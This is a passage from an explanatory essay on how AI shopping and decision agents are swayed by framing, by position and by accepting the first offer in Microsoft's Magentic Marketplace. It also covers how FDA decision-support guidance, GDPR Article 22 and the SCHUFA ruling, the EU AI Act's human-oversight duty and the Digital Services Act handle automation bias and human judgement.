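Some of the messages contained information, such as a claim that 10,000 customers had bought the product, which an agent cannot easily check. Others only reworded a fact. Models would pay one of the largest premiums for a product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". This is better evidence of a mistake than the grocery experiment provides, because the two sentences mean the same thing. However, the main tests used older models, including GPT-4o.

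Delegation therefore moves the effects of choice architecture from the person to the software, where the person is less likely to notice them. Someone reading a page can see that a product is at the top or has a label, but someone who receives a finished order sees only the product. An assistant could check whether product order affects its choice by choosing several times, with the products rearranged each time. If it picked the same product every time, it could buy it. Otherwise, it could show the user the products it had picked.

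### The first offer

Agents can also choose badly when they must find the options themselves. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's simulation of an online market, customers' AI agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for an offer. A customer was satisfied only if the order included everything they had asked for, so comparing offers mattered.

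The agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some markets. In such a market, a business would gain more from replying quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

More search results also made customers worse off. When a search for Mexican restaurants returned 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrived early and were accepted.

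This looks like choice overload, but it may be easier to fix in software than in people, because boredom won't keep software from waiting for ten offers. A developer could require an agent to collect several offers before paying. A good shortlist also helped. When the market gave agents the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

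The design of the market affects which biases appear. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favored certain positions in the mock shop but showed almost no position bias among three identical businesses in Microsoft's search results. Tests in one shop may therefore not predict well what an agent will do in another.

### Recommending or deciding

People may be more willing to use an assistant if they can overrule it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 people who played managers of competing firms. Two firms sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper firm and would pay at most 4. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. If only one cut its price to 3, it took all the customers and earned 180.

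The researchers offered some participants an algorithm that had learned to keep prices high. It charged 4 as long as the other firm did, and answered a price cut by charging 1 in the next round. If the other firm then also charged 1, each earned 30, so the firm that cut its price earned 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4.

A third of the participants set every price themselves. Another third could hand all their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game, and the rest could get its recommendations and override them in any round. Across the five games, between 45% and 86% of those offered the algorithm adopted it. Adoption was significantly higher when the algorithm only recommended prices, but fell over time in both groups.

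People were more willing to use the algorithm when they could override it, but they did not necessarily use it better. Participants often overrode its recommendations or undercut its prices, and by the last game, prices were lower in both groups with the algorithm than among people without it, which hurt the firms but benefited their customers. Developers who keep users in control to encourage adoption should therefore also check what users do with that control.

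### What people want to hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks, from finding recipes to getting help with emotional distress, and each person considered nine of them, one from each area of life. Participants were more willing to automate tasks in communication and travel than in mental health, physical health or professional work.

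People wanted more automation if they trusted the AI more, had already used AI for the task, or expected to save money, and less if they thought it would make the activity less fulfilling. The concern about fulfillment resembles Scanlon's demonstrative value, since someone who enjoys planning a holiday may want to do it even if software could plan a better one. In their own words, participants often said they wanted the AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say.

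These are stated preferences, and people may behave differently when an assistant offers to save them an hour. Their trust can also be out of date. In an experiment with travel, grammar and image tasks, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who believed the AI was accurate handed it more decisions. But in one analysis, participants changed that belief only about half as much as the evidence justified. People may therefore keep delegating for too long after seeing an assistant make several mistakes, and delegate too little after seeing it improve.

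Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude can raise concerns about how a user wants something done, but should generally then do it the user's way. OpenAI's guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, also leave final decisions to the user and tell the assistant not to steer people towards an agenda of its own.

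Such rules give less guidance when the user has not made a choice. In the grocery experiment, for example, an agent could accept every preselected product without disobeying anyone. To leave such choices to the user, an assistant would first have to recognise which ones the user cares about. Asking about every product would defeat the purpose of delegating, but an assistant could ask once whether the user prefers organic food and remember the answer.

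### A short menu for the machine

Another way to limit an assistant is to restrict its choices. Suppose a health service lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams and gels. A doctor approves every prescription at first and later checks only a sample.

The list works like a strict menu, except that it restricts the software instead of the person. The AI can still pick the wrong cream, but it cannot pick acne tablets such as isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. This limits the harm a mistake can do, even after a doctor has stopped approving each prescription.

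Restricting software also avoids some of the objections to restricting people. A strict menu can insult a competent adult or force a doctor to sign a diagnosis she thinks is wrong, but an AI loses nothing of value when it has fewer options. The restriction burdens patients who need something that isn't on the list, so they must have an easy way to reach a doctor. A shopping agent could have similar limits, such as a maximum price and a list of approved sellers, and let the user decide on anything outside them.

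## When does the law require options or human judgement?

Developers of medical software in the United States have had a legal reason to offer options. From 2022 until January 2026, their software could avoid regulation as a medical device if it gave a doctor a list of treatments, but not if it named a single one. European law protects a human role in some decisions but does not require software to offer a list of options.

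### The four US criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A developer whose program counts as a device may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In December 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software in a law called the 21st Century Cures Act. According to the agency's current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program must meet four criteria to qualify:

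1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

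A single blood sugar result counts as medical information under the second criterion. Software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor fails the first criterion, because the stream counts as a pattern.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the software show the doctor when a patient's data are missing. Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, fails this criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check the advice, so it is still a device.

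The exemption covers only advice to health professionals. A program that showed treatments A, B and C to the patient instead of the doctor would be a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk patient software. The patient knows best how much fatigue matters, but is less able than the doctor to check the recovery figures.

### From a list to a single answer

The third of the four criteria uses the plural "recommendations", though none of them mentions a list. The law firm Covington thinks the FDA put significant weight on that plural (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)). The FDA (2022) decided that a program failed the third criterion if it gave a specific output or directive. A program met the criterion if it listed treatments, even in order of priority, but not if it named one chemotherapy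 drug or gave a risk score.

Developers could still sell software that made a single recommendation, but they had to treat it as a device, so the rule gave them an incentive to show a list instead.

The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and revised it on 29 January. The agency still holds that software giving a single specific output fails the third criterion. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Officials confirmed at a public briefing in March that this policy also covers software that gives a single risk score, where a single score is clinically appropriate (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026)).

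The table shows how both versions apply to the three treatments and to risk scores. The software is assumed to meet the other three criteria, except in the entries for the alarm and the display for patients.

| What the software shows | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor sees A, B and C | Exempt | Exempt |
| A doctor sees 1. A, 2. B, 3. C | Exempt | Exempt |
| A doctor sees "Recommended: A", and B is also appropriate | Device | Device |
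| A doctor sees "Recommended: A", and nothing else is appropriate | Device | Device, but rules not enforced |
| A doctor sees a long-term risk score | Device | Device, but rules not enforced if one score is appropriate |
| A nurse gets a sepsis alarm | Device | Device |
| A patient sees A, B and C | Device | Device |

One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency does not intend to enforce the rules for this software. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample interacts with light) to diagnose the infection, it would fail the first criterion and the rules would apply in full.

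Another example is software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as exercise and painkillers or a referral to a spinal surgeon. The agency does not intend to enforce the rules here either, as long as a health professional reviews the recommendation. The rules would apply if the software did the same for people with acute back pain after an accident, who might need treatment immediately.

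Small differences in wording can also matter. Under the 2022 guidance, software that "identifies" a specific chemotherapy drug from the patient's diagnosis and biopsy was listed as a device. The 2026 version drops that example and adds one of a program that tells the doctor the patient is in the group for which the agency has approved a particular drug. This program is exempt if it also meets the fourth criterion. A busy doctor might treat the two messages as the same advice.

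The new policy may not last. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) points out that a decision not to enforce a rule is policy rather than law, so a later administration could reverse it. A company that removed the list from its product might then have to restore it or apply for clearance.

### The dispute over the list rule

The FDA based the 2022 rule on automation bias, arguing that people are more likely to accept an answer without considering other information when they see only one than when they see several. A doctor shown both pneumonia and heart failure as possible diagnoses has to think about what distinguishes them, but may look no further if shown only pneumonia. On this view, a list keeps doctors using their own judgement, which is also the purpose of the fourth criterion.

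Critics replied that some cases have only one reasonable answer, and according to Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance*, the rule forced many developers to show several options even then. Suppose some patients could have only A or C, and the developer added C just to make a list. If 2% of these patients received C by mistake, the average chance of recovery would fall by 0.6 percentage points. If doctors learned to ignore the extra entry instead, the list would do no harm, but it would not protect anyone from automation bias either.

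Much of this argument comes from law firms that advise software companies, and they give no figures for how many developers padded their lists. But MedTech Dive reports that Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms for heart conditions, found the clarity of the 2022 guidance helpful.

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the agency in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance and state that software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment. The agency rejected that petition and another on 17 January 2025 (Ropes & Gray, *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health*, 2025). A year later, it loosened some of the positions it had defended (National Law Review), without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call the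 lack of public comment unusual for changes of this size.

### How well the evidence supports either side

The only source the FDA cited for its claim about single answers was a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on automation bias in time-critical decisions. The 2026 guidance omits the sentence comparing a single answer with a list, and instead cites the paper for the claim that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent.

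Experiments give the list rule only limited support. Comparing several routes did not reliably protect the airline pilots from the computer's poor suggestion. The two osteoarthritis studies had opposite results, and neither measured whether doctors noticed bad advice.

The 2022 rule also exempted a ranked list with A at the top but not a display reading "Recommended: A", though the two may have similar effects. People favour the top of a list even when the order is arbitrary, and a doctor has more reason to do so when the software has ranked the options by merit.

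The image-labelling experiment by Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared a single answer with a list more directly. People did better with the model's top answer on easy images and with a list on hard ones. This fits a rule that allows one answer in clear cases and expects several in unclear ones, which is close to the 2026 policy. But the participants were members of the public labelling photographs, and some of the lists contained dozens of labels, so their task differed from that of a doctor choosing between two or three diagnoses.

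A better test would randomly assign doctors to see either one recommendation or a short list in cases that specialists consider clear, including some where the software is wrong. If doctors with the list caught more of the software's errors without making more mistakes in the other cases, the 2022 rule would have a sound basis.

### Who decides that only one option is appropriate?

The answer matters more under the 2026 guidance because the developer's freedom from enforcement now depends on it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate", and the National Law Review adds that the guidance does not specify how the agency will judge it. In practice, the developer decides first. It can ask the agency for an opinion before selling the product but does not have to, and the agency could disagree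 later.

Another of the FDA's examples comes closest to a standard: software that suggests possible diagnoses may show just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". This test is sensible if all mistakes are equally serious, but an unlikely diagnosis can still determine what a doctor should do. In the earlier example of the patient who was short of breath, treating at once could cause harm of up to 2 for a common illness and up to 100 for a blood clot, while scanning first could cause at most 5. Even with a 4% chance of a clot, the expected harm of treating at once could reach 2 + 0.04 × 98, or about 5.9. The doctor should therefore scan first, but a display that showed only pneumonia would omit the reason to do so.

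Probability is even less useful for treatments. Several antibiotics can often treat the same infection, and two patients with the same back pain may reasonably disagree about whether to risk surgery. When officials presented such examples at the March briefing, they assumed that each had one appropriate output, which a developer would need to establish.

A developer who looked only at recovery could conclude that A is the one appropriate treatment because it has the highest recovery rate. That would ignore fatigue and the lorry driver who needs B. Calling a treatment "clinically appropriate" can therefore hide the same kind of value judgement that McDougall found in Watson's ranking. The fourth criterion offers some protection, because a doctor who can see what the software considered may notice that fatigue is missing.

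The developer could also test its own claim by giving, for example, 100 past cases to outside specialists who have not seen the software's answers and asking them to name every reasonable option. If they named a second treatment in 15 of the cases, the software should show more than one option in cases like those.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit is a typical example.

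There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data.

European data protection authorities' guidelines, revised in 2018, require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under these guidelines, a company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever a software-generated score implies.

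The EU Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but it gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

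The court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, it might be that neither company had to explain the result. SCHUFA would escape Article 22 because it had only calculated the score, and the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU court left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

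The ruling is based on actual influence over a decision rather than formal authority to make it, so a company would not necessarily avoid it by giving employees a list of options. If employees always took the first option on a ranked list, the ranking would determine the result much as a score does.

The court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much. If a bank refuses 97 of the 100 applicants with the lowest scores, its staff may be following the score, or they may have read each file and reached the same view. The bank could test this as an American university did with its admissions officers, by randomly showing loan officers one of two equally accurate scores. If the officers' decisions on the same applicant changed with the score, they would be using it.

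The right under Article 22 to give one's own view can bring in facts that neither the model nor the employee has, such as a new job that is not yet in the credit file. It also gives the applicant someone to argue with, which matters even if the answer stays the same. These benefits do not depend on humans being more accurate than software. Most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm made the results worse, and loan officers might do the same.

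### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 22 gives rights to people affected by decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include software for credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, and AI in many medical devices.

The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

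This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The FDA in 2022 and the EU were both worried about automation bias but chose different remedies. Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows a single recommendation if the person who receives it can question and reject it. It relies on people being aware of the bias, which is a weakness. Doctors trained in AI still made less accurate diagnoses when a language model gave them flawed advice, and doctors who distrusted AI followed false labels about as often as those who liked it. Reminding staff about automation bias is therefore unlikely to be enough unless they also have time to check the advice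 and evidence to check it against.

Article 14 would also make it difficult to use a strict menu, which allows no choices outside its list, in a high-risk system. Members of the public labelled images more accurately with this restriction, but a doctor who could not enter an unlisted diagnosis could not override the system through that display. The developer would probably need to allow unlisted diagnoses or let the doctor work without the software, even if this slightly reduced average accuracy.

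### An option without profiling

The EU does require an option in one setting, when large online services recommend things to read, watch or buy. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that works without profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests. A social network can comply by letting people see posts in chronological order.

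Being able to choose between ways of ranking doesn't guarantee the user a good list. A ranking without profiling can still serve the platform's interests, because profiling concerns only the data that a ranking uses. For example, the platform in Schleef's lottery experiment could have stopped using each person's attitude to risk and still put the lotteries that cost it least at the top. A separate duty to explain the main factors behind a ranking could help users notice this, if they read the explanation.

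The Act lets platforms keep the profiled version as the default, so the option may do little for people who never change their settings. It is also less useful if the setting does not last. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, in its case against Meta over Facebook and Instagram. Users could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps went back to the profiled feed when reopened. The court ordered Meta to let users in the Netherlands make a lasting choice. Meta said it would appeal.
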